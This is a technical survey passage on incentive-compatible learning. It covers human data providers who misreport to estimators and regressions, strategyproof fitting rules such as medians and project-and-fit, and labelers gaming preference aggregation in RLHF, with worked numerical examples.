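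Computer scientists have also studied the order of moves in *prediction games*, where a learner faces a party that generates the data and has its own costs, which aren't necessarily opposed to the learner's. In 2009 Brückner and Scheffer analysed games with simultaneous moves, and in 2011 games in which the learner moves first, with spam filtering as the application. These games resemble strategic classification, since the other party changes the data to which the learner applies its model. Moving first can hurt the learner only if it mispredicts the other party's reaction, because a learner that predicts correctly can always do at least as well by announcing the rule it would have used in the simultaneous game.

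Eliminating all manipulation usually harms the learner more than it helps. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (Jagadeesan and Viviano, 2024) examines a journal that decides which results to publish when researchers can bias their findings at a personal loss that grows with the size of the bias. If the journal publishes everything above a cutoff, researchers whose results fall just below it will bias them enough to pass. The journal could prevent this by deciding before it sees any results, but it would then direct readers to findings that should not change their decisions.

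The best rule in the model raises the cutoff above which publication is guaranteed and publishes results just below it with some probability. Some researchers still manipulate their results a little, but the journal accepts this because a slight distortion does readers very little harm, while a result that changes their decisions helps them noticeably. This conclusion depends on readers taking published results at face value.

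### Analysts who choose their own method

A provider can also bias the analysis of genuine data. The learner may let an expert choose which variables to include or which cases to compare, because the expert knows more about the subject, and the expert may make those choices to favor a particular result.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, looked for this effect in an earlier experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. Before starting, the researchers were asked whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams' 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

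The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. These differences are small, but after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, experience, skills and team size, the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams grew to 0.085 (standard error 0.031). They attribute about two-thirds of the gap to combinations of five choices, such as whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as the yearly flow. Other participants, who reviewed the designs without seeing the results, rated those of both pro- and anti-immigration teams lower on average than those of moderate teams.

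Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but not their conclusion. They argue that the variable coding effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer statistically significant once this is corrected. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that there was no coding error and that nothing in the comment requires them to change their conclusions.

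Much of the dispute concerns the adjustment for disciplines, which produces most of the gap. Borjas and Breznau defend it by arguing that a researcher's training may influence both political views and methods. The critics, quoted in the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, answer that an association that appears only after an adjustment needs a specific justification. Both sides tried many alternative models. Borjas and Breznau found an effect significant at the 10% level in 88% of 883 models, while Auspurg and Brüderl found no significant effect in 81 of 84.

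The evidence that preferences drove the estimates is weak. Only nine teams opposed immigration, nobody assigned opinions at random, and Borjas and Breznau call their findings exploratory. The experiment does show that competent analysts with the same data and question can reach very different answers, so an analyst who prefers a particular result has considerable freedom to reach it.

### Requiring an unbiased estimator

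Dictating the method limits this freedom but wastes the analyst's expertise. Spiess (2025), in *Optimal Estimation When Researcher and Social Preferences Are Misaligned*, asks which methods a learner should allow when the data come from a randomised experiment. The learner, which Spiess calls the designer, might be a journal or a drug regulator. The provider is an investigator who chooses the *estimator*, the formula that turns the data into an estimate of the treatment's average effect.

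The investigator's private information is her knowledge of the subject, such as which participant characteristics predict outcomes. The designer wants a small average squared error, but the investigator may want an estimate close to some other target, such as a large effect that is easy to publish. The designer cannot check her knowledge or her motives, so any rule it sets again amounts to a menu, here a menu of estimators. She has to choose one before she sees the outcomes, because otherwise she could pick whichever permitted estimator gave the answer she wanted.

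Spiess proposes a menu of all unbiased estimators, those whose average over the random assignment equals the true effect. Write τ for the true effect, t for the investigator's target and τ̂ for the estimate. If τ̂ is unbiased, the cross term in the squared error averages to zero, and

E(τ̂ − t)² = E(τ̂ − τ)² + (τ − t)².

She can't influence the last term, so to get as close as possible to her own target on average, she has to make the estimate as accurate as possible.

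In a working paper with the same title, Spiess (2017) illustrates this with one worker who would earn $1,190 with job training and $1,080 without it, so the true effect is $110. A fair coin decides whether the worker gets the training, and we see only one of the two figures. We get an unbiased estimate of the effect if we double the earnings and make the result negative when the worker was not trained. The estimate is either $2,380 or −$2,160, which averages $110, but its standard error is $2,270.

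The investigator can improve the estimate by first subtracting a guess at the worker's earnings. With a guess of $1,100, the estimate is $180 or $40, depending on the coin. The average is still $110, but the standard error falls to $70. The guess cannot introduce bias as long as it doesn't depend on the coin or on the worker's own outcome, because an error in the guess raises one of the two possible estimates by as much as it lowers the other.

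Now suppose she wants to report $500. A guess of $940 gives an estimate of $500 if the worker gets the training, but −$280 if not. Her average squared distance from $500 is then 304,200, compared with 157,000 for the guess of $1,100 and 152,100 for the best possible guess, $1,135, which makes the estimate $110 either way. She does best by using what she knows to predict earnings well. Without the restriction, she would choose a formula that always gives $500.

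Spiess builds on a model by Frankel in which a school principal lets a teacher grade the students. If the teacher is generous to everyone by the same amount, fixing the average grade makes the teacher choose the grades that the principal would want. Fixing the total works in the same way for a broker who wants both weights in the loan model to be higher by the same unknown amount. If the lender requires the weights to add up to 1, the broker picks the pair with that sum that is nearest to the true weights. For two independent, uniform weights, the lender's loss is then 0.083 however large the bias is, which is half its loss from ignoring the report. With biases of 0.1, the lender would lose only 0.02 by trusting the broker, so a fixed total is useful mainly when the bias is large or unknown.

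Requiring unbiasedness can also reduce accuracy, because the most accurate estimator usually has some bias. It pulls noisy results towards what the investigator already has reason to expect. But the designer cannot tell whether the investigator is pulling them towards her honest expectation or her preferred answer. Spiess proves that fixing the bias in advance is minimax optimal, meaning that it minimises the designer's expected loss against the worst investigator it might face. The theorem covers investigators who want their estimate to be close, in squared distance, to some target, whatever that target is. The fixed bias need not be zero if the designer has its own information about the likely effect, but with little information a value near zero is the natural choice.

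An outsider can verify that an estimator is unbiased by checking how the investigator constructs it. Spiess shows that if each participant gets the treatment independently with a known probability, every unbiased estimator has the same form as the job-training example, averaged over participants, with the guess for each participant based only on data from the others. If the guess also used the participant's own outcome, it would partly copy that outcome, and subtracting the guess would pull the estimated effect towards zero. If the experimenters instead fix the total number of treated people, the other participants' assignments reveal the missing one, so each guess has to leave out two people. Ordinary linear regression with control variables generally breaks these rules and can be biased.

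The investigator can follow the rules by committing in advance to an algorithm that makes the guesses. The algorithm can search through any number of models, since the search never uses the outcome it is adjusting. Alternatively, she can split the data among colleagues who don't share what they see. *Econometrics with Misaligned Preferences* (Spiess, 2023) gives an example with six observations. One researcher studies the last three and predicts the first three, another does the reverse, and neither has to specify a method beforehand. The working paper shows that with two researchers, under fairly mild conditions, the estimate becomes as precise in large samples as any standard method allows.

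The alignment fails, for example, when an investigator hopes to find no significant effect, as in a check that is supposed to show none, because she then wants a noisy estimate. In the job-training example, she could leave out the guess and get a standard error of $2,270, and the estimate would still be unbiased.

The method also relies on random assignment. The immigration teams used survey data from countries whose immigration levels had not been randomly assigned, so no rule for splitting the data would have guaranteed them an unbiased answer. Spiess also restricts what the investigator does with the data but assumes the data are genuine. A loan broker who can invent records could follow every rule about splitting them and still get the weights he wants.

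## When the learner's own penalty makes lying pay

A provider may have reason to lie even when the learner has the same goal. Suppose the right answer for each person equals some attribute x, but the learner shrinks the coefficient on x from 1 to 0.8 to guard against overfitting. For a person with x = 2, it predicts 1.6 instead of 2. If she knows about the shrinkage, she can report x = 2.5 and get the right answer, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.

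The provider here is the person the prediction is about, and her report describes only herself. The learner fits its rule to a genuine sample of other people and then applies it to whatever she reports. Both want an accurate prediction for her, but the learner's training loss also includes a penalty on the coefficients.

Three penalties are common. The *Lasso* penalizes the absolute size of each coefficient, *ridge regression* penalizes its square, and the simplest penalty adds a fixed amount for every nonzero coefficient. The Lasso and the fixed penalty set some coefficients to exactly zero, which drops those variables from the model, while ridge regression only shrinks the coefficients. Statisticians accept the resulting bias because coefficients fitted to a small sample without a penalty partly follow its noise.

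### The model selection curse

*The Model Selection Curse* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018) studies a person with a single yes-or-no attribute. In an invented example, a program sets the dose of a drug, and the right dose is 10 for a non-smoker and 11 for a smoker. The program has one past observation from each group, equal to the right dose plus noise that averages zero, and it incurs a fixed penalty of 8 if it uses smoking as a variable. The patient, who cannot see the observations, tells the program whether she smokes. She wants to minimize the expected squared error in her dose.

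If the program uses the smoking variable, it fits both observations exactly. If it drops the variable, it predicts their average for everyone, which adds half the squared gap between them to its loss. It therefore keeps the variable only if the gap is at least 4. The true gap is 1, so smoking stays in the model only when noise has widened the gap considerably.

Suppose the noise is −1 with probability 3/4 and +3 with probability 1/4. The gap then reaches 4 only when the smoker's observation is 3 too high and the non-smoker's is 1 too low, making the observations 14 and 9. This happens with probability 3/16. The patient's answer has no effect in any other case, so only this one matters when a smoker decides what to say. If she tells the truth she gets 14, which is 3 too much, and if she denies smoking she gets 9, which is 2 too little. Lying reduces her expected squared error from about 3.4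 to 2.5.

Eliaz and Spiegler named the effect after the winner's curse in auctions, where winning suggests that the bidder overestimated the prize. The penalty in the example is reasonable because it reduces the expected squared error from 3 to about 2.5, averaged over one honest smoker and one honest non-smoker.

### When honesty is still best

With a single yes-or-no attribute, lying helps only when noise and a penalty are both present. Without noise, the program receives 10 and 11. A penalty may pull the two doses towards their midpoint, 10.5, but never past it, so a smoker is still better off with the smokers' dose. She also cannot undo the shrinkage by exaggerating, because she can only answer yes or no.

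Without a penalty, the program runs ordinary least squares. An honest smoker has an expected squared error of 3, all of it from noise, and lying would raise it to 4 by adding the square of the true gap. This result depends on equal sample sizes. If the program had thousands of observations from non-smokers and one from a smoker, a smoker who denied smoking would get a dose very close to 10. Her squared error would be about 1, so she would do better by lying, because the slightly wrong dose would be much less noisy than the unbiased dose she would get by being honest.

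For lying to help, the noise also has to be asymmetric. In the example, when the program keeps smoking as a variable, the midpoint of its two doses is 11.5, which is above the smoker's right dose, so the lower dose is closer. With symmetric noise, errors are as likely to raise the midpoint as to lower it by the same amount, whatever the gap between the doses, so the midpoint is right on average. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that honesty is optimal under symmetric noise for any true effect and any combination of the fixed charge and the Lasso penalty.

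A larger sample does not necessarily remove the curse. If the penalty per observation stays the same as the sample grows, the paper's formula implies that a smoker in this example still prefers to lie whenever the true gap is below about 1.14. But she gains almost nothing by lying, because the program hardly ever keeps the variable. With 100 observations per group and a true gap of 1, the program would keep it only if noise widened the gap by about 12 standard deviations. Practitioners reduce the penalty as the sample grows, but the paper leaves open whether they reduce it fast enough to make honesty optimal.

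### Several attributes

Symmetric noise no longer guarantees honesty when there are several attributes. In *On incentive-compatible estimators*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2022) assume normally distributed noise and the same number of observations for every combination of yes-or-no attributes. They find that three attributes can be enough for the data provider to benefit from lying, even without noise.

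Suppose the baseline dose is 10, three attributes change it by +1.1, −0.9 and −0.9, and the program drops any effect smaller than 1. Half the sample has each attribute, so when the program drops one, it in effect gives everybody half of that attribute's effect. A person with none of the three should get 10, but the two dropped effects each take off 0.45, so she gets 9.1. If she claims to have the first attribute, she gets 10.2, which is much closer to 10. Each omission causes a small error, but the errors add up, and she can offset them by misreporting an attribute the program still uses.

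Eliaz and Spiegler prove that with noise and at least two attributes, some beliefs about the effects make lying worthwhile. Ordinary least squares remains incentive-compatible in this balanced design. They say the same of ridge regression and conclude that dropping variables is crucial to the incentive to lie, but their own condition for honesty contradicts this, because shrinkage alone can make lying worthwhile. Suppose the baseline is 10 and ridge regression shrinks effects of 0.1 and −1 to 0.08 and −0.8. A person with neither attribute should get 10, but she gets 9.91 if she is honest and 9.99 if she claims the first attribute.

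The incentive to lie depends on what the person believes. If her beliefs about the effects are independent of one another and symmetric around zero, she cannot predict the direction of the errors, and honesty is best. Honesty is also best if she is sure that at most one attribute matters.

She may have more reason to lie if she expects the effects to be similar and to point the same way. Suppose a recommendation system uses cookies to record visits to ten websites, and each visit raises a user's ideal amount of sports coverage by 1. If the system shrinks each effect to 0.8, its predictions are too close to the average, 5. A user with one cookie should get 1 but gets 1.8, and she can get 1 by deleting the cookie. A user with five cookies gets the right amount. A user with nine should get 9 but gets 8.2, and she cannot fake a tenth cookie to raise it. Eliaz and Spiegler conclude that only users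 with relatively few cookies have a reason to delete them.

They also claim that comparing honesty with deleting every cookie is enough to tell whether honesty is optimal. This fails for a user who has two cookies and whose right amount is 2. She gets 2.6 if she keeps both, 1.0 if she deletes both, and 1.8, the closest to 2, if she deletes one.

### The Lasso in large samples

In *Non-Manipulable Machine Learning*, Caner and Eliaz (2021) ask whether the Lasso becomes incentive-compatible when the penalty adjusts to the sample size. They allow numerical attributes and more attributes than observations.

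Suppose the honest prediction has error e and a lie moves the prediction by m. The squared error then changes by m² + 2me, from e² to (e + m)². Since m² is never negative, lying can reduce the average squared error only if m tends to offset e. If the honest errors vanish fast enough relative to the possible lies as the sample grows, no error remains for a lie to offset.

The errors must vanish on average, but the usual guarantee for the Lasso, *consistency*, ensures only that large errors become rare. Rare errors can still dominate an average if they are large enough. Caner and Eliaz therefore require the penalty to stay above a threshold that depends on the probability that the usual error bounds fail. A penalty that is too small lets many irrelevant variables into the model, and a user who expects this may gain by reporting zero for those variables. The penalty must still fall towards zero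 as the sample grows, because otherwise the shrinkage would persist.

Their second condition limits the number of relevant attributes. With s relevant attributes out of p, and n observations, the quantity

s^(3/2) · √(ln p / n),

multiplied by terms for the size of the attributes and of the lies, must go to zero.

These conditions are sufficient in the limit but guarantee nothing for a particular sample. The paper leaves open whether a smaller penalty would also work when lies can be of any size. The published version, *Should Humans Lie to Machines?* (Caner and Eliaz, 2024), extends the result to generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, but still only in the limit. In one of the paper's simulated cases, with 20 relevant attributes out of 500 and 400 observations, the quantity above is about 11. Reducing it to 1 would take about 50,000 observations.

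In the simulations, each relevant attribute had a true effect of 1, and users who lied added the same amount to every attribute. With 500 attributes and 400 observations, the mean squared error was 24.4 for honest users and 334 for those who added 5. Adding just 0.2 raised it slightly, to 24.7. Honest users also had lower errors in the other comparisons.

But the simulations did not test a lie that undoes shrinkage. Adding 5 to every attribute moves the prediction by five times the sum of the fitted effects. The reported increase in error implies that this sum was typically about 3.5, whereas the true effects add up to 20, so the penalty had removed most of the total effect. Doubling every attribute would have offset some of this shrinkage. The reported averages imply that a user who did so would have had a mean squared error of at most about 21, lower than an honest user's. A larger sample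 would not have solved the problem, because the penalty formula Caner and Eliaz used in the simulations never falls below about 1.04, however many observations there are.

### Whether people find the best strategy

To benefit from lying, a user has to know roughly how the learner's predictions go wrong. Eliaz and Spiegler do not assume that ordinary users work this out. In one interpretation they give, a failure of incentive compatibility means that users would benefit from advice to misreport, which firms could sell much as they sell search engine optimization.

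Hagenbach and Salas tested how well people do without such advice in *Strategic Information Disclosure to Classification Algorithms* (2025). They asked 970 participants in the United States six questions with two main answers each, such as whether they were married, had children, supported nuclear power or preferred chocolate to vanilla ice cream. In each of four rounds, an algorithm tried to guess a participant's answer to one of these questions, the target. Participants chose which of their six answers to reveal, but could not change them.

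Participants started each round with £3.20. They lost 20 pence for each hidden answer, and £2 times the probability the algorithm assigned to their true answer. The algorithm was a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each revealed answer as a separate piece of evidence, and it had learned the correlations from 505 other people. It did not use the fact that an answer was hidden as evidence.

Hiding the target answer was always worthwhile. If the target was marital status, a married parent should also have hidden that they had children, because parents in the training data were more likely to be married. An unmarried parent should have revealed that they had children, to mislead the algorithm.

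Participants chose the best set of answers in 34% of rounds. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the algorithm used correlations learned from about 500 people. This group chose the best set in 31% of rounds, compared with 37% for the others, apparently because the explanation led people to look for correlations that did not exist. When the target was ice cream, which had almost no correlation with the other answers, the explanation lowered the share of best choices from 50% to 37%. It made no significant difference when the target was marriage or nuclear power.

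Many participants also missed a real correlation. Men were more likely to support nuclear power, so men in favor and women against should have hidden their gender as well as the target answer. Without the explanation, only 8% of them chose the best set, compared with 48% of men against and women in favor, who only had to hide the target answer.

The experiment does not test the model selection curse, since participants wanted the algorithm to fail and could not lie. But if most people struggle with six answers and a simple classifier, few are likely to work out which way a penalized regression will err for people like them. Users might still learn by trial and error, because someone who deletes cookies can see whether the recommendations improve, whereas participants got no feedback between rounds.

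### From personal attributes to training data

The loan broker's position is different because he supplies the records the lender uses to fit its rule. Ordinary least squares is incentive-compatible in the sense that a person cannot gain by misdescribing herself to a rule fitted to other people's genuine data. That result does not apply to the broker, who can change the labels to get higher weights from ordinary least squares if he wants them. The large-sample result doesn't apply either, since it assumes that the training sample is genuine.

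The lender's penalty can give the broker a reason to lie even when he has no bias of his own. Suppose the broker wants exactly the least-squares weights for the three applicants, 1/3 each, but the lender adds a ridge penalty of 0.75 times the sum of the squared weights. The fitted weights shrink to about 0.27, which is 80% of 1/3. If the broker multiplies every label by 1.25, so that he reports 0.25, 0.25 and 1.0, the fitted weights return to 1/3.

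The penalty determines whether this lie makes the rule more accurate for future applicants. If the shrinkage suits the amount of noise in the labels, a broker who cares about future accuracy has no reason to undo it. If he knows the labels are more reliable than the lender assumes, undoing some of the shrinkage helps them both, but he could instead tell the lender, who could then reduce the penalty.

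## Several providers whose data are pooled

When a learner pools data from several providers, its only purpose is often to serve them, so its loss is the sum of theirs. If there were only one provider, the same hypothesis would minimize both losses and there would be no conflict. With several, the providers' interests conflict with each other, so the learner has to compromise, and a provider can shift the compromise by misreporting its data.

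Dekel and colleagues give the example of a search company that pays people to score web pages for the query "Jaguar". To help pages about the cat, an animal lover may score the car maker's site far too low, and a car enthusiast may respond by scoring it far too high.

In this work the learner commits to a fitting rule before the data arrive and usually makes no payments. It looks for a *strategyproof* rule, under which no provider can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A rule is *group strategyproof* if no coalition can misreport to benefit at least one of its members without harming another member.

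### Why a median resists exaggeration

Suppose a chain sends the same number of shirts to each of three stores, which need 10, 12 and 20. Each manager wants that number to be as close as possible to her own store's need. If headquarters sends the mean of the reported needs, it sends 14 when everyone reports honestly. The third manager can get exactly 20 by claiming to need 38. The first manager then has a reason to understate her need, and headquarters can't learn much from either report.

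If headquarters sends the median, honest reports give 12. The third manager gains nothing by claiming 38, or even 1,000, because the median is still 12. She can move it only by reporting less than 12, which takes it further from 20. Similarly, the first manager can only raise it, and the second already has what she wants. Collusion doesn't help either, because the median rises above 12 only if the first or second manager reports more than 12, and whichever does so gets a number that suits her less.

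Both rules are forms of ERM, the mean with squared loss and the median with absolute loss.

### One example from each provider

Dekel and colleagues extend the comparison from single numbers to prediction rules. In their simplest case, each provider holds one example, with public features and a private label, and cares only about the prediction for that example. They borrow an illustration from Perote and Perote-Peña, in which a trade union sets one hourly wage for a whole sector. The hours worked in each firm are public, but the firm's expected profitability is not, and workers in profitable firms may exaggerate it to raise the wage.

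Dekel and colleagues prove that ERM with absolute loss is group strategyproof in this case if the hypothesis class is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The class of linear rules is convex.

To see why a single provider can't gain by lying, suppose the rule fitted to honest labels gives him too low a prediction. Raising it by an amount g, without overshooting his label, would reduce his own loss by g. The learner did not do this, so it would have increased the others' total loss by at least g. If he reports a different label, the same rise reduces his loss as the learner measures it by at most g, because the loss is absolute, so it still would not lower the total loss. Convexity extends the argument to lies that would push the prediction past his true label. Since several rules may have the same total loss, the learner also needs a fixed way of breaking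 ties, such as choosing the rule whose predictions have the smallest sum of squares.

Under squared loss, raising a prediction by a given amount reduces the learner's loss more when the reported label is further above it, which rewards exaggeration. Dekel and colleagues prove that for every strictly convex loss whose slope grows without limit, there are labels for which a provider gains by lying, unless the hypotheses can fit any set of labels exactly.

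Losses that flatten out with distance can also reward misreporting. Suppose the loss is the square root of the distance between prediction and label, and four providers have labels of 1, 2, 4 and 6. The best constant prediction is 2. If the fourth provider reports 4 instead of 6, the best constant becomes 4, and its distance from his true label falls from 4 to 2.

The learner can still add a penalty to absolute loss. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) proves that ERM remains group strategyproof if the learner gives the providers' losses different weights and adds any convex penalty on the hypothesis, provided it fixes both in advance. The argument above still applies, with the penalty added to the others' losses. The website user who deleted a cookie to offset shrinkage could do so because she was changing a feature in a rule already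 fitted to other people's data. A provider who reports a label to absolute-loss ERM cannot offset shrinkage by exaggerating, because an exaggerated label has no more influence on the fit than an honest one.

### Several examples from each provider

Absolute loss no longer guarantees honesty once a provider holds several examples and cares about his average loss on them. Suppose the learner must choose one constant, the first provider's labels are 1, 1 and 0, and the second's are 0, 0 and 1. The labels are evenly split, and the tie-breaking rule selects 0, which is wrong for two of the first provider's examples. If he changes his 0 to a 1, the learner chooses 1, which is wrong for only one of them. He gains by hiding his minority label because it pulls the fit away from the constant he prefers overall. The departments voting on a strike at the Hebrew University had the same incentive.

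Dekel and colleagues propose a rule called *project-and-fit*. The learner first finds the hypothesis that best fits each provider's own data. It replaces that provider's labels with the hypothesis's predictions, then runs ERM on all the relabeled data. In the example, the first provider's labels become 1, 1, 1 and the second's become 0, 0, 0. Neither provider can gain by lying, because the learner already counts all his data in favor of the constant he prefers. The rule is group strategyproof for constant predictions.

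The disadvantage is that the learner ignores minorities within each provider's data. Suppose 100 departments of 100 teaching assistants vote on a strike. In 51 departments, 51 assistants are for it and 49 against, and in the other 49 departments everybody is against. Project-and-fit counts all 100 votes in each department as votes for the majority's choice. This gives 5,100 votes for the strike and 4,900 against, so the strike goes ahead although 7,399 assistants oppose it. Only 2,601 would have opposed calling it off, so the total error is 2.8 times the minimum.

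For constant predictions the factor never exceeds 3. At least half of the relabeled values are at or below the chosen constant, and so are at least half of the true labels behind those values. Therefore at least a quarter of all the true labels are at or below the constant, and similarly at least a quarter are at or above it. If the best constant is higher by d, then at most three-quarters of the labels are above the chosen constant, and each of these adds at most d more to the chosen constant's loss than to the best constant's. At least a quarter are at or below the chosen constant, and each of these adds d more to the best constant's loss than to the chosen constant's. Apart from a part common to both, the average loss is therefore at most 3d/4 for the chosen constant and at least d/4 for the best one.

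No strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee a better factor, even with two providers. Dekel and colleagues consider one provider whose labels all equal y and another whose labels all equal some distant value y′. They show that for some such pair of values, any strategyproof rule with a bounded factor must give an answer almost exactly at one of the two, say y. If just under half of the first provider's labels then change to y′, he still prefers y, but only barely. The rule must keep its answer equally close to y, because otherwise he would report his old labels. It must do this even though about three-quarters of all the labels now equal y′.

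### Lines and dictators

Project-and-fit also works for rules of the form y = ax, but not for lines with an intercept. Let the first provider's (feature, label) examples be (0, 0) and (4, 1), and the second's be (1, 1) and (2, 0). A line fits any two points with different features exactly, so relabeling changes nothing. ERM with absolute loss then gives the line y = x/4, and the second provider's average error is 5/8. If she reports (2, 1) instead of (2, 0), the best fit becomes y = 1, and her average error on her true labels falls to 1/2.

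Dekel and colleagues suspect that no good rule exists for such hypotheses. They draw on the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, a result from the 1970s about voting rules that choose among three or more options without using chance. If voters may rank the options in any order and every option can win, a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favorite always wins.

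The theorem does not apply directly to regression, because providers cannot have every possible ranking of hypotheses. A manager who needs 20 shirts, for example, never prefers 10 to 15. This restriction makes the median possible. Dekel and colleagues conjecture that the restriction no longer helps when the hypotheses are linear with two or more weights and each provider holds at least three examples. If they are right, a strategyproof rule that can return every hypothesis must be a dictatorship in that setting, unless the learner can use payments.

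A dictator's choice can be arbitrarily bad for the others. Suppose the first provider has two examples with features close to 0, both labeled 0, and the second has two with features close to 1, both labeled 1. The line y = x fits all four almost perfectly. But fitting either provider's data alone gives a flat line, which is off by 1 on both of the other provider's examples.

So far the providers have cared only about the examples the learner collected. In practice a provider may care about many more cases, from which the learner draws a sample. Dekel and colleagues show that if, for every hypothesis, the provider's average loss on the sample is within ε/2 of his true average, he can gain at most ε by lying to a rule that is strategyproof on the sample. The sample size needed grows as 1/ε², but only logarithmically with the number of providers.

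### Other strategyproof ways to fit a line

When each provider holds one example, absolute-loss ERM is not the only strategyproof way to fit a linear rule. In 2004 Perote and Perote-Peña proposed a large family of rules for fitting a line to points on a plane. Chen and colleagues found a mistake in their result, gave counterexamples, and identified three stricter conditions under which the rules are group strategyproof.

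One of these conditions leads to a method that statisticians call the *resistant line*. In a simple version, the learner splits the points into a left and a right group by their public feature, then chooses the line that makes the median residual (the reported label minus the prediction) zero in each group.

Suppose a provider in the left group has a label above the line. If his lie changes the line, the new line must cross the old one somewhere among the right-hand points. Otherwise it would be above or below the old line throughout the right group, and the median residual there would not be zero. So on the left, the new line is either entirely above the old one or entirely below it. If it were above, every left-hand residual that had been zero or negative would become negative. If the group's size is odd, these residuals make up more than half of it, so the median would be negative whatever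 he reported. The new line must therefore be lower on the left, which puts it further from his label.

Chen and colleagues' main result extends this idea to any number of features. With d features and a label, the data lie in d + 1 dimensions. The learner forms d + 1 groups and fits a flat surface that divides all of them at once, as the resistant line divides its two groups. The proof uses a discrete version of the *Ham Sandwich Theorem*, under which a single flat cut can halve d + 1 objects in d + 1 dimensions. The rule is group strategyproof only if the groups satisfy a condition.

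They also study *impartial* rules, under which a provider's label never affects the prediction for his own example. He then gains nothing by lying alone, but two providers can collude by each changing his label to suit the other.

A learner that cares about squared loss has to give up some accuracy to get honest reports. Chen and colleagues prove that no strategyproof rule can guarantee less than twice the squared loss of ordinary least squares. When the learner is estimating a single number, the median meets this bound. The median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, so using it at most doubles the total squared error. In the shirt example, the total rises only from 56 to 68.

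All these results assume that the features are public. A provider who can also invent features, like the loan broker, can influence the fit in ways that the proofs do not cover.

### Yes-or-no labels and random dictators

In classification, a provider with a single example has no reason to lie, because a false label can only make the learner less likely to classify that example correctly. For providers with several examples each, Meir and colleagues found good strategyproof rules in two special cases. In one, only two classifiers are available, as in the strike vote. In the other, all the providers label the same examples but disagree about the labels.

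When the providers all label the same examples, the learner can use a *random dictator* mechanism. It picks one of the n providers at random and deploys the classifier that makes the fewest errors on that provider's labels. No provider gains by lying, because his labels matter only if the learner picks him, and honest labels then get him the classifier he likes best.

The expected number of errors, added up over all the providers, is at most 3 − 2/n times the minimum. Write eᵢ for the number of errors that the best overall classifier makes on provider i's labels, and E for the sum of these numbers. Suppose the learner picks provider j. His favorite classifier differs from his labels on at most eⱼ examples, and so does the best overall classifier. The two classifiers therefore differ from each other on at most 2eⱼ examples. Each other provider i then suffers at most eᵢ + 2eⱼ errors, and j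 himself suffers at most eⱼ, which makes a total of at most

E + 2(n − 1)eⱼ.

Averaging over the n possible dictators gives (3 − 2/n)E.

Without the random choice, no such guarantee is possible for every class of classifiers. Suppose there are three folders of 100 emails each and three classifiers, each of which accepts one folder and rejects the other two. A provider can rank the classifiers in any order, depending on how many emails in each folder he would accept. A rule with any finite guarantee must be able to return each classifier, because any of them may match everybody's labels perfectly. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if such a rule is also strategyproof and does not use chance, it must be a dictatorship.

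Now suppose that nine of ten providers would accept exactly the first folder, while the tenth, the dictator, would accept 50 emails from the first folder and 51 from the second. He prefers the classifier for the second folder because it makes 99 errors on his labels, compared with 101 for the other classifier. His choice makes 200 errors for each of the other providers, which brings the total to 1,899. The classifier for the first folder would make only 101 errors in total, so a fixed dictator leads to almost 19 times the minimum number of errors. Picking the dictator at random leads to 281 errors on average, or 2.8 times the minimum.

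### Preference data for language models

Developers of language models often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They ask people, called labelers, to compare pairs of responses, fit a reward function to the comparisons, and train the model to produce responses with a high reward. Labelers may disagree about what a good response is, and a labeler who wants the model to favor certain opinions has a reason to misreport her preferences.

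*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers k labelers, each of whom values a response by a weighted sum of its features and is the only one who knows her weights. The learner pools their answers to maximise the average reward over all the labelers. The larger the gap in reward between two responses, the more often a labeler chooses the one she values more. In the standard model used in the paper, she chooses it 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when the gap is 3. A labeler can therefore exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than she would if she answered honestly.

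Suppose response A scores 1/2 on each of two features, while response B scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. One labeler cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second, each with a weight of 1. If both are honest, the total reward is 1 for A and 3/4 for B, so the learner chooses A. The first labeler would rather have B, which is worth 3/4 to her instead of 1/2. If she reports a weight of −1 on the second feature, the reported total for A falls to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4, so the learner chooses B. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this example to show that a labeler can gain by lying to a method that maximises average reward. A similar lie also works against a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler.

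They also show that a single labeler can destroy almost all the value of the result. In their construction, all labelers but one mildly prefer A. B is worth a tiny amount to the remaining labeler and nothing to the others, but it scores highly on a feature nobody cares about. The remaining labeler claims to care about that feature as strongly as the model allows, which makes B win.

This works only because the honest preferences are mild. Each is 1/(k − 1) as strong as the strongest preference allowed, so one liar can outweigh all of them together. The learner loses nearly all the reward it could have achieved. But the paper defines the learner's aim as average reward, and by that measure the loss is only 1/k of the most a labeler could ever get. The preprint's proof leaves out this division by k.

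A strategyproof method can do just as badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labelers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, however much data it has. If every response has its own feature, labelers can rank the responses in any order, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again. Suppose each of ten labelers has a different favorite, worth 1 to him and nothing to the others, and all ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice gives a total reward of 9.9, but a dictator picks his own favorite, for a total of 1.

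Choosing the dictator at random does not help here, although it did in classification. In classification, if a compromise classifier makes few errors on the dictator's labels, the dictator's favorite classifier must be similar to it, so the other providers cannot lose much. But one labeler can find two responses almost equally good while the others value only one of them. Gibbard proved in 1978 that the only other kind of strategyproof random rule restricts the choice to a fixed pair of options. With many possible responses, such a pair will seldom include the shared second choice.

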